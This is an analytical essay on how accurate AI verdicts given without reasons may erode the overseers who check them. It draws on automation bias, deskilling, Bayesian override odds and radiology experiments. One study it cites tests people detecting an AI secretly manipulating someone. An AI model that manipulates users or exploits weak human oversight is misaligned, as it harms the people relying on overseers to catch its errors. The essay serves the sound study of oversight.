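# Whether accurate AI predictions without reasons weaken the judgment of the people who oversee them

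## Accurate answers without reasons, and the person who must check them

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the power to accept or override a system's output and expecting them to catch its mistakes. Hospitals, courts and insurers already work this way, and a growing number of laws require it. Oversight protects people only if the person in charge can tell when the system is wrong. Since the early 1980s, researchers have suspected that working with a good automatic system for a long time weakens that ability. Many AI systems add to the difficulty by giving answers without reasons.

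In breast screening, for example, a radiologist might open a mammogram and see a BI-RADS category suggested by software next to the image. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), describes BI-RADS as a standard system for categorizing findings on breast images; a category is not a diagnosis, but it helps doctors decide on the next step. Suppose the software suggests category 2, a benign finding, without an explanation. The radiologist can agree, and the woman goes home until her next screening, or disagree and call her back for more tests. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* calls software used this way a concurrent assistant, as distinct from software that replaces one of two human readers or sorts the examinations beforehand.

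The suggestion is nearly always right, in part because cancer is rare among women who come for screening. In MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial with about 106,000 participants, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, according to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*. Another 1.55 per 1,000 were found between screening rounds. Some of those tumors were probably not visible at screening, but even if all of them are counted as misses, radiologist and software together missed about one cancer for every 650 women. The radiologist in the example could plausibly read hundreds of mammograms between one mistaken "benign" and the next.

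### Terms

This radiologist is an overseer, a person who can accept or override an AI's prediction and whose job includes catching its errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader idea of oversight that also includes developers who watch a system's performance over weeks and compliance officers who enforce regulations. An overseer in the narrower sense deals with the individual case while there is still time to change the outcome.

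The software displays a verdict, which is an answer without usable reasons, such as "a 30% chance of rain" or a chess engine's best move. A prediction is opaque when the overseer cannot inspect or check the grounds for it, even if the system could in principle supply them. Even a ten-line formula is opaque to a nurse who sees only the score.

Calibration is the match between how confident someone says they are and how often they are right. A radiologist who reports being 90% sure on a hundred mammograms is well calibrated if about ninety of those readings prove correct, and the same test applies to an AI's probabilities. Discrimination is the ability to tell cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. A radiologist shows it by overruling the software mainly on the mammograms it has misread. Someone can have calibration without discrimination if they know that the software errs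 on one case in fifty but have no idea which one.

Automation bias means accepting an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it, or missing something because the system didn't flag it. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow but still accepts the software's "benign" reading makes an error of commission. One who misses the shadow because the software didn't mark it makes an error of omission. If the image shows no sign of the tumor, a radiologist who follows the AI is unlucky rather than biased, because there was no available evidence to overlook. Sánchez notes that researchers first described the bias in aviation and later in medicine.

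Unaided performance is how well a person does a task without the AI, such as the share of cancers a radiologist finds when the software is down. Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance caused by working with an aid. For example, after a year with the software, a radiologist may find a smaller share of cancers without it than before it arrived. This is deskilling if using the software caused the drop, rather than, say, a change in the patients.

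### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is older than machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) began by observing that engineers regard the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can, yet leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. That usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

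Operators need skill to take over from an automatic system, and they lose that skill if they don't use it. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that after a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Knowledge fades in a similar way, since people retrieve best what they use often, and knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Yet operators have to step in when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also feared that the next generation of operators would lack these skills, because the first people to monitor automatic plants had learned them by running the plants by hand, and their successors would not have done so.

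Watching is also hard. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for at most about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Operators stop checking automatic controls effectively after seeing them work acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

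A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors by more exact criteria. The operator can therefore judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what basis a person can accept a decision that human judgment was not good enough to make. The human monitor, she wrote, "has been given an impossible task." The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

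Bainbridge supported this argument with scattered studies and did not measure anyone's decline. Some of the argument fits radiologists badly, because a plant operator waiting for an alarm has little to do, while a radiologist still sees every image and may still read it with care. How far the argument applies depends on how much of the task the person still does.

### Four claims

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's reasoning to AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer." The phrase covers at least four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

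One possible effect is that people follow the software's wrong verdicts. A researcher can test this in an afternoon by showing radiologists some cases labelled with a deliberately wrong category and comparing their answers with those they give without the software. People could follow wrong verdicts on their first morning with the software, before losing any skill.

A different claim is that people stop noticing errors once errors become rare. To test this, a researcher has to vary how often the AI is wrong and see whether the overseer catches a smaller share of its mistakes when it makes fewer. An overseer who reliably spots bad suggestions when a third of all suggestions are bad may still miss them when only one in several hundred is.

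The deskilling claim is about how well overseers perform without the AI, so testing it requires measuring their unaided performance before and after months of ordinary use. Overseers could lose skill without anyone noticing as long as the software keeps running and stays accurate.

Finally, people may learn little from answers alone. This matters most for beginners, who have no earlier skill to lose. A researcher could test this by training some people with bare answers and others with explanations or their own practice, then giving everyone new cases to solve unaided. Bainbridge noted in passing that people remember information better the more they have worked on its meaning, so a display that saves operators from having to think might also leave them knowing less about the plant.

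*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates overreliance, a single failure of judgment such as accepting a wrong output, from overdependence, a lasting habit of letting the system do one's thinking. The paper observes that the two can reinforce each other but can also arise independently. The evidence is uneven, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) calls the best-known medical finding on deskilling "a contested first signal."

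### Accuracy and opacity as separate causes

A verdict like the one in the mammography example is both accurate and given without reasons, and either property could cause the four harmful effects.

If overseers lose attention because errors are rare, better explanations will do little to restore it. Someone overseeing software that is right 99 times in 100 would meet very few errors even if it printed its complete, correct working every time, and might well stop reading the working by the second week. By contrast, software that gave no reasons and was wrong on every third case would give its users plenty of practice at disagreeing with it. The difficulty of learning from bare answers seems to come more from the missing reasons, because a learner who never sees them has only the pattern of right answers to apply to the next case.

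Bainbridge discussed both causes, accuracy and opacity. On accuracy, she remarked that operators stop checking controls that have long worked well. To address opacity, she said that a computer whose decisions a person must monitor in detail should use methods the person can follow, even if they are somewhat less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the computer cannot trace back through its steps to find where the disagreement begins.

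Another possible cause involves neither. People who see an answer before forming their own may shift their judgment toward it, which psychologists call anchoring. A wrong answer from a trusted colleague might have the same effect. An experiment that compares people who have AI with people who don't changes all of these factors at once, so it can show that there is an effect but not which factor caused it.

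### Why medicine, weather and board games

Whether people can develop sound judgment depends heavily on the environment they practice in. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein come from rival traditions, one that catalogues errors of intuition and one that studies intuition that works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agree that an expert's hunch should be judged by how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience teaches only when feedback is immediate and accurate. An environment can be predictable enough to learn from even when it involves a lot of chance. In poker, for example, good play reliably improves the odds, and people can learn it.

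Doctors, weather forecasters, and chess and Go players have all worked with strong computer predictions for years, but they differ in how soon and how clearly they find out whether a prediction was right.

In medicine, feedback often comes late or never. When a radiologist wrongly agrees with a prediction of "benign," the cancer may surface a year or more later, possibly at another clinic. Further tests soon settle the cases of women whom the radiologist calls back, but the radiologist loses track of most of those sent home. Whole hospitals can also fail to notice a system's errors. Hundreds of them in the United States used the Epic Sepsis Model, which raises an alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who then evaluated it across 38,455 hospitalizations found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88%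 of its alerts were false. The model was inaccurate, but its users had not recognized how inaccurate. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, so they cannot judge calibration across a population.

Weather forecasters receive computer-produced forecasts, called guidance, which they can adopt or change. They learn within hours or days whether a forecast was right, so over a season they can count how often their changes improved the guidance. Few radiologists can do the same for their disagreements with an AI.

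A chess or Go player who tries out a move on an engine learns within seconds if the engine rates another move higher. But these corrections come from the engine itself, and engines now play far better than any human, so the player has no independent way to confirm most of them. The result of the game is evidence, but only weak evidence about any single move.

The comparison is limited because the fields differ in more than feedback. A missed cancer does far more harm than a lost game. Chess players also seldom oversee an engine, since no one asks them to approve its moves before it makes them, so the evidence from board games is mainly about what people learn from answers.

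### Who relies on overseers, and Green's objection

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that overseers can interpret the output, override it and halt the system, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. It is unusual for a statute to name a psychological tendency, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. An annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the duty's start date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for those under Annex I.

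American health insurance is moving in the same direction. According to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), seven states passed laws in 2026 on the principle that an algorithm should not make the final decision to refuse coverage, and more than a dozen now have rules on AI in such decisions. The National Law Review reports that in Washington State, only a licensed physician or other licensed health professional may now deny prior authorization on grounds of medical necessity.

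AI developers depend on overseers too. When a system acts on a user's behalf, the user often has to approve so many steps that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers also train models on human feedback, including people's ratings of AI outputs. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if people get worse at spotting errors, their feedback may train the next model to repeat those errors.

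Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the oversight required. Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed from around the world, twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. On Green's reading of the research, people mostly cannot do what any of these versions requires. They discount accurate recommendations, rely on inaccurate ones, and often make outcomes worse when they override the algorithm. Bainbridge's argument explains part of this. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, and Green holds that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one.

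Green thinks the policies not only fail but also do harm, by giving the public a false sense of security and shifting blame from the officials and vendors who chose a system to the employee using it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial-recognition match, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. Green wants agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

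The claim that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one seems too general. A radiologist can check a marked spot on a mammogram at a glance, but may have to read the whole image again if the system gives only a category. Green also reports an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Many of the government algorithms in question also have high error rates, so they differ from a system that is nearly always right.

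Green also questions whether people can oversee algorithms at all, which is a separate issue from whether working with AI makes them worse at it. A judge who could never tell a good risk score from a bad one has no such ability to lose, so a study of decline needs to measure people's ability before they start using AI. Green doubts that design or training can fully fix the problem, but treats how much better design could help as an open empirical question. One idea Green considers worth testing is having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

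## What an overseer needs in order to catch an error

Green found that people often make outcomes worse when they override an algorithm. This happens because an AI that is right more often than a person is also right in most of their disagreements. So a person needs a better reason to override it than having reached a different answer, and how much better depends on how accurate each of them is.

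### The odds at a disagreement

Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, and q the share the person gets right working alone. Suppose that every case has a yes-or-no answer and that the errors are independent, meaning that the person is just as likely to be wrong where the AI is right as where it is wrong. The AI is then right and the person wrong in a share p(1 − q) of all cases, while the person is right and the AI wrong in a share (1 − p)q. Given that exactly one of them is right, the odds that it is the AI are

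p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q)

In 1,000 cases, an AI that is right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) makes 50 errors. A person who is right 80% of the time (q = 0.80) judges 40 of those 50 cases correctly without the AI, and gets 190 of the other 950 wrong. The two therefore disagree 230 times, and the odds that the AI is right in a disagreement are 190 to 40, or 4.75 to 1.

A person who overrode the AI at every disagreement would replace its answers with their own, and accuracy would fall from 95% to 80%. Accepting every answer would keep accuracy at 95%. To reach 99%, the person would have to override the AI in exactly the 40 cases where they are right and it is wrong. Overriding can't correct the AI's other ten errors, because the person gets those cases wrong too.

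| AI accuracy (p) | Person's accuracy (q) | AI errors per 1,000 | AI errors the person judged correctly alone | Cases where only the AI is right | Odds for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 50 | 40 | 190 | 4.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 285 | 8.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 10 | 8 | 198 | 24.75 |

If the person's accuracy falls to 70%, the number of catchable errors drops only from 40 to 35, but the person has to find them among 320 disagreements instead of 230. A better AI has a larger effect, even if the person loses no skill. When the AI is 99% accurate, there are eight catchable errors among 206 disagreements, so the AI is right in about 25 disagreements for every one in which the person is right.

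Knowing which answer is more likely to be correct is not always enough to decide what to do. A radiologist may reasonably call a woman back on a one-in-six chance of cancer, because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary test. Average accuracy can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Nearly every woman who comes for screening is healthy, so if the software suggests "benign" and the radiologist suspects cancer, the odds in favor of the software are probably much higher than its overall accuracy implies. A hospital would need to calculate the odds separately for each kind of verdict.

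### Evidence about the single case

Evidence can outweigh odds of 4.75 to 1 in the AI's favor only if it turns up more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a radiologist notices that the image is blurred around the spot in question. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds given new evidence, the blurring favors an override if it is more than 4.75 times as common in disagreements where the AI is wrong as in those where it is right.

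Say the radiologist sees blurring in 60% of the disagreements where the software is wrong and in 10% of those where it is right. Overriding the software whenever the image is blurred would correct 24 errors and introduce 19, raising accuracy slightly to 95.5%. If blurring appeared in 20% of the disagreements where the software is right, the same policy would still correct 24 errors but introduce 38, lowering accuracy to 93.6%.

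General doubt about the software does not help an overseer catch errors, because it applies equally to every case. A radiologist may know that the software errs on one case in twenty and, out of caution, override it in a random half of their disagreements. Over 1,000 cases, that would correct 20 errors but introduce 95, lowering accuracy from 95% to 87.5%. The radiologist is well calibrated about how often the software errs but has no ability to discriminate between its right and wrong answers.

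The more accurate the AI is, the stronger the evidence an overseer needs to override it. Overriding because of the same blurring improved on the old software's results, but it would do harm with software that is right 99% of the time. If the blurring were still six times as common when the software is wrong, a radiologist who overrode because of it would correct about five errors and introduce about 20.

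People's confidence in their own answer can also be evidence. The formula equals the AI's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), divided by the person's, q/(1 − q), which is 19 divided by 4 in the example. So people should override the AI when they are more likely than it is to be right about the particular case. Someone who is right 80% of the time overall might be right on 99% of 500 easy cases and 61% of 500 hard ones. By overriding only on the easy cases, this person would correct about 25 of the AI's errors, introduce about five of their own and raise accuracy to 97%. But they would have to know which cases they find easy, and the AI would have to be no more accurate on those cases than on the rest. The second condition often isn't met, since a clear image is probably easier for the AI too.

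Gaube and colleagues write that detecting errors depends on how detectable they are, how well the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Training can improve a radiologist's ability to identify errors, but it can't make an error visible in an image that contains no evidence of it. If the software gives only a category, the radiologist can find signs of a mistake only in the image or in information the software didn't have, such as a recent injury to the breast.

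### Copying the verdict

The 40 catchable errors are in cases the person would have judged correctly alone. Someone who sees the AI's verdict first may copy it instead of making their own judgment. If the person copies the verdict in a share a of cases, and the copying is spread evenly over all cases, only 40 × (1 − a) errors remain catchable. If they copy it half the time, 20 remain. Experiments that deliberately give clinicians wrong suggestions are one way to estimate a.

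Copying is hard to detect from results because it raises the person's accuracy. If someone who is right 80% of the time copies half of their judgments from an AI that is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises to 87.5%. A hospital that compared radiologists' readings before and after it bought the software would see an improvement, and patients would benefit. But the radiologists would be only half as useful as a check on the software as they were before.

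The loss is smaller if people copy the AI mainly when they have little idea of the answer. A guess in a yes-or-no case is right half the time, so on some of the 40 "catchable" errors the person may have been right only by luck, with no grounds for rejecting the AI's answer.

### Errors that people and AI share

A radiologist and the software may both miss a faint tumor in dense tissue. When errors are correlated like this, the person is less accurate than usual on the cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose the person is still right on 80% of the 1,000 cases overall but on only half of the AI's 50 errors. The number of AI errors the person can catch falls from 40 to 25, and the odds that the AI is right when the two disagree rise from 4.75 to 1 to 7 to 1.

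The errors could also overlap less than chance would predict, which would help the overseer. But even if the overseer judged all 50 of the AI's errors correctly, they would still be wrong on 200 cases that the AI got right, so the odds in a disagreement would favor the AI by 4 to 1. However much the errors overlap, the cases where only the AI is right outnumber the cases where only the overseer is right by 150, the difference between 950 and 800. As long as the AI is more accurate overall, it is more likely than the overseer to be right when all the overseer knows is that they disagree.

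*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the errors of people and an AI overlap. The researchers gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested knowledge, fact-finding, reading long texts and detecting deception. On 952 of them, the model's most frequent answer was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the people would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but the actual figure was 8.9%.

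Part of this gap arises because some sets of questions are hard for everyone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, the people scored 12.5% and the model 19.3%. But the expected figure is still about 12% when it is calculated separately for each set and the results are combined, so the people and the model also tended to fail on the same questions within a set. This overlap raises the odds in the model's favor from about 2.2 to about 3.1.

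When judging whether an AI was secretly manipulating someone, the people scored 83.3%, slightly better than the model's 81.7%. The people were good at spotting social manipulation, while the model was good at spotting technical threats. An overseer is most useful on tasks like this, where the person notices a kind of problem that the AI tends to miss.

Xu and colleagues then tried to identify the questions on which the people should be trusted over the model. Someone who always knew which to trust would have beaten the model by 8.9 percentage points. The best rule based on stated confidence gained 0.4 points, too little for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The researchers had already adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy, but that confidence was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers, so it would have given an overseer little help in telling them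 apart. On the deception tests, it separated them no better than a coin toss.

The people in this study were not experts, and much stronger models were available at the time. Radiologists reading mammograms may share more or fewer errors with their software. A hospital can find out only by having both read the same cases independently.

### Microsoft's diagnostic study

In some tasks the AI is now so far ahead that the formula gives lopsided odds even without shared errors. In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who debate a case. The main set was 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the procedure. A doctor or an AI starts with a few sentences about a patient,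 asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, which has the full case file, releases only the findings requested. Once the doctor or AI commits to a diagnosis, a third model grades it against the published one.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the benchmark's complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% with access to textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

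If the errors are independent, the odds for the system on the hard cases are about 8.7 to 1 against a physician with references. In 1,000 such cases, the system would make 170 errors, and the physician would have diagnosed about 61 of those cases correctly. Without references, the physician would have diagnosed only about 37 correctly, and the odds double to about 17 to 1. References make a physician a considerably better overseer, but still a weak one. On the emergency cases, the odds are about 4.5 to 1, close to those in the first example.

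A diagnosis can have more than two possible answers, however, so the physician and the system can disagree and both be wrong. If their errors are independent, that would happen in up to 109 of the 1,000 hard cases, more than the 61 in which only the physician is right. Good reason to doubt the system's diagnosis is therefore not enough reason for physicians to trust their own. Ordering another test or asking a specialist may be better than overriding the system.

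The 8.7 figure probably understates the odds on these cases, because a case the system gets wrong may also be harder than average for a physician. If physicians were right on only half as many of the system's errors as independence implies, the odds would be about 16 to 1. The published averages don't show how often physicians are right when the system is wrong, but a study Microsoft plans with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston might. EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations.

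These odds don't carry over directly to a clinic. Nori and colleagues point out that the journal cases include no patients who are healthy or have a harmless condition, so the benchmark could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. The physicians were also generalists working alone, who in practice might have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Accuracy also varied among physicians. In the 2025 version, which did not allow references, the best of 21 physicians diagnosed 41% of cases correctly, about twice the average.

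### Is deference rational?

Odds like these support an objection to the claim that accurate verdicts erode judgment. The objection is that following a better predictor is rational and shouldn't be mistaken for decline. A physician who accepts MAI-DxO's diagnosis at almost every disagreement is making the choice more likely to be right. A radiologist who overrides the software less often each year may simply have noticed that it keeps getting better.

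The objection is correct about behavior. When the AI's accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, a rational overseer will override it much less often, so a falling override rate alone is not evidence that the overseer's judgment has weakened. The same caution applies to one of Xu and colleagues' results. On the questions where the model was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with brief explanations. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had answered incorrectly. Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but people did not get worse where the model was wrong, and someone who sensibly trusted a better-informed adviser could produce much the same pattern.

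Still, an overseer who rationally defers to the AI does not give the institution the safeguard it wanted. If the overseer always accepts the AI's verdict, accuracy stays at the 95% the AI would have achieved alone, and the hospital pays for an independent second opinion it doesn't get.

Deference is also rational only while the AI is as accurate as the overseer believes. Software can do worse after an update or at a hospital with different patients, and its users may not realize how inaccurate it is, as with the Epic Sepsis Model. Overseers who keep forming their own judgments can notice a decline because they disagree with the AI more often. In the first example, they disagree on 230 of 1,000 cases. If the AI's accuracy fell to 80%, they would disagree on about 320, and they could see this increase before anyone knew the correct answers. They could accept every verdict and still get this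 warning, as long as they reached and recorded their own view instead of only copying the AI's.

Rational deference and the erosion of skill can also reinforce each other. If a careful reading almost never changes the decision, a busy radiologist has little reason to read carefully. If they lose skill as a result and their accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, the odds in favor of the software rise from 4.75 to 8.1, which makes deferring even more reasonable. The radiologist behaves sensibly at every step but becomes less able to catch an error.

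### Telling deference from lost judgment

An overseer who rationally defers to the AI and one whose judgment has eroded will both accept its predictions, so researchers have to measure something other than acceptance. The most direct measure is unaided performance before and after using the AI, ideally with a comparison group that works without it throughout. Overseers whose judgment has eroded will do worse on the second test than on the first, while those who merely deferred will do as well as before.

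Researchers can also ask for the overseer's judgment before revealing the software's verdict, and then record the final decision. If the software wrongly calls a scan "benign" and a radiologist accepts that, the first judgment shows whether they had noticed the problem. A radiologist who first wrote "suspicious" saw it but deferred to the software, while one who first wrote "benign" missed it and is the only one of the two who would have made the error without the software.

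Another measure uses the overrides. It borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say so. Suppose two radiologists each override 24 of the software's 50 errors and 19 of its 950 correct verdicts. A year later, each catches only 14 errors, but one now overrides five correct verdicts while the other still overrides 19.

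The radiologist with five wrong overrides has become more demanding about evidence without losing discrimination, and now adds a net nine correct answers instead of five. The radiologist with 19 wrong overrides has lost discrimination, and those overrides now lose more correct answers than they gain. The standard measure of discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two override rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. It stays at about 2.0 for the more demanding radiologist and falls to about 1.5 for the other.

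Researchers can also test for habit by switching to a less accurate version of the AI. A rational overseer who learns of the decline will override the AI more often, mainly where they are confident in their own reading. People who keep accepting verdicts at the same rate are probably following a habit. Researchers would have to announce the change in one test and leave participants to discover it in another, because a person may respond sensibly to an announced decline but miss an unannounced one.

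Every measure that uses the AI's own mistakes needs many of them. Software that is right 99% of the time makes only ten errors in 1,000 cases, far too few to tell whether one radiologist's ability to catch them has changed. A hospital would have to combine many radiologists' cases, wait years or deliberately add wrong verdicts.

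## Following a wrong verdict: experiments with clinicians

Researchers test how clinicians respond to a wrong verdict by either planting wrong verdicts among right ones or collecting cases that real software has misread.

### Wrong categories on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, with a suggested category on the screen. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the system was a simulation. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

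The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The figures for their experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
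| 10.8 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The least experienced radiologists were the most likely to accept a category that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for needless tests. They gave median ratings of 9 out of 10 for the AI's accuracy and 2 out of 10 for their own skill.

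These percentages compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones. The radiologists never read any without a suggestion, a limitation the researchers acknowledged. So the 60-point drop among the least experienced includes both the harm done by wrong suggestions and the loss of the help they got from right ones.

The earlier model of copying gives a rough idea of the split. If radiologists copy a share a of the suggestions and have an accuracy of u on the rest, they are right in a + (1 − a)u of the cases with a right suggestion and in (1 − a)u of those with a wrong one. The gap between the two equals a. On this model, the least experienced group copied 60% of the suggestions and would have been right 49% of the time alone, so right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about as much.

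The most experienced group copied only 37% of the suggestions and would have been right 72% of the time alone. Right suggestions raised their accuracy by 10 points. Although this group copied less, wrong suggestions still lowered their accuracy by 26 points because they had more correct judgments to lose. The model assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that radiologists copied as often on easy cases as on hard ones, and neither is certain. This group also had only five radiologists.

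Sánchez points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of any system in clinical use, and it's hard to say which way this distorts the result. Radiologists who notice several bad suggestions in one sitting may grow suspicious, so they might follow a wrong suggestion more readily at work, where they rarely see one. Real software also tends to fail on difficult images, while researchers can plant an error on an easy one, where a radiologist is more likely to catch it. On the other hand, no patient depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual.

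### Chest X-rays with and without AI

Unlike the mammography experiment, an experiment on chest X-rays also tested radiologists without AI. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked radiologists to decide which of 90 patients needed a follow-up CT scan for possible lung cancer. The radiologists read the same X-rays four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with invented AI results of "normal" or "abnormal". Twelve of the results were wrong. The researchers excluded one of the six radiologists, who had partly seen through the cover story, and analyzed the answers of the other five.

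For four patients with cancer, the AI result was a false "normal". The radiologists missed these cancers an estimated 2.7% of the time without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time when they saw the false result, depending on how the researchers presented it. For eight healthy patients, the AI result was a false "abnormal". The radiologists sent these patients for a needless scan 51.4% of the time without AI, and between 80.5% and 86.0% of the time with it. When the AI's results were right, the radiologists did better with them than without.

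So the wrong verdicts made radiologists give up correct judgments they would have made alone. The size of the effect is much less certain, because five radiologists each read four cancers, for only 20 readings per session.

### The same advice from a colleague

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a proposed diagnosis anchors physicians, who then look for features that fit it. Physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, but software often gives its answer before they have reviewed it.

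This explanation is not specific to machines, and their experiment tested whether the source of the advice matters. They gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with written advice that was accurate for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians were told it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

The 138 radiologists in the study rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as much. Under either label, wrong advice sharply lowered the accuracy of both the radiologists and the other 127 physicians, who worked in internal or emergency medicine. The label may still matter in some settings. In a follow-up experiment with the same materials but only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports higher accuracy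 when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI.

About 28% of the radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice, and another 28% got both of those cases wrong. If every radiologist had an even chance of being misled each time, the split would be similar, with a quarter misled twice and a quarter not at all. Gaube and colleagues see the split as evidence that some physicians are much more susceptible than others, but two wrong suggestions per person are too few to give a hospital much reason to think it could identify radiologists who resist bad advice.

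Physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. Some who followed bad advice may therefore have doubted it, but not enough to reject it.

### Missing what the software didn't mark

In the experiments so far, clinicians saw a wrong answer on the screen, and those who accepted it made an error of commission. Studying errors of omission requires a different kind of experiment, in which the software fails to mark some cancers. News reports sometimes use these terms differently. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), for example, counts any false alarm as commission and any missed cancer as omission.

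In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied omissions with 10 readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with commercial software, while a camera tracked their eyes. The software marks suspicious regions and scores each out of 100. Its errors were real, but the researchers deliberately included 14 cases in which it had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had marked something harmless.

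For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (about 10 cancers caught) without AI to 39% (five or six) with it.

The readers also searched these images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that reduced search left tumors undetected. But the difference is only about two fixations a minute, which seems too small to explain the loss of four cancers in 14. Readers may also have looked straight at some of the tumors and dismissed them because the software had marked nothing there.

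False alarms had the opposite effect to that in the chest X-ray experiment. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whose images carried a false mark, compared with 21% when they read the same images without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI. Only two did so with AI, although the software displayed three marks. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10, and these low scores may have reassured the readers more than the marks alarmed them.

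Both results could also be explained by the readers recalling fewer women overall for further tests in the second round. That would lower the number of cancers they found and raise the number of healthy women they cleared. Because the AI round always came second, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the software from such a shift.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports the same pattern in a larger study, where radiologists also read with AI in the second round. Half of the 758 women had cancer. With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found in the first round and found 16 they had missed, so their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. But the share of healthy women they correctly cleared rose from 67% to 86%. Their overall ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts, as measured by the standard d′, rose from about 1.3 to about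 1.8.

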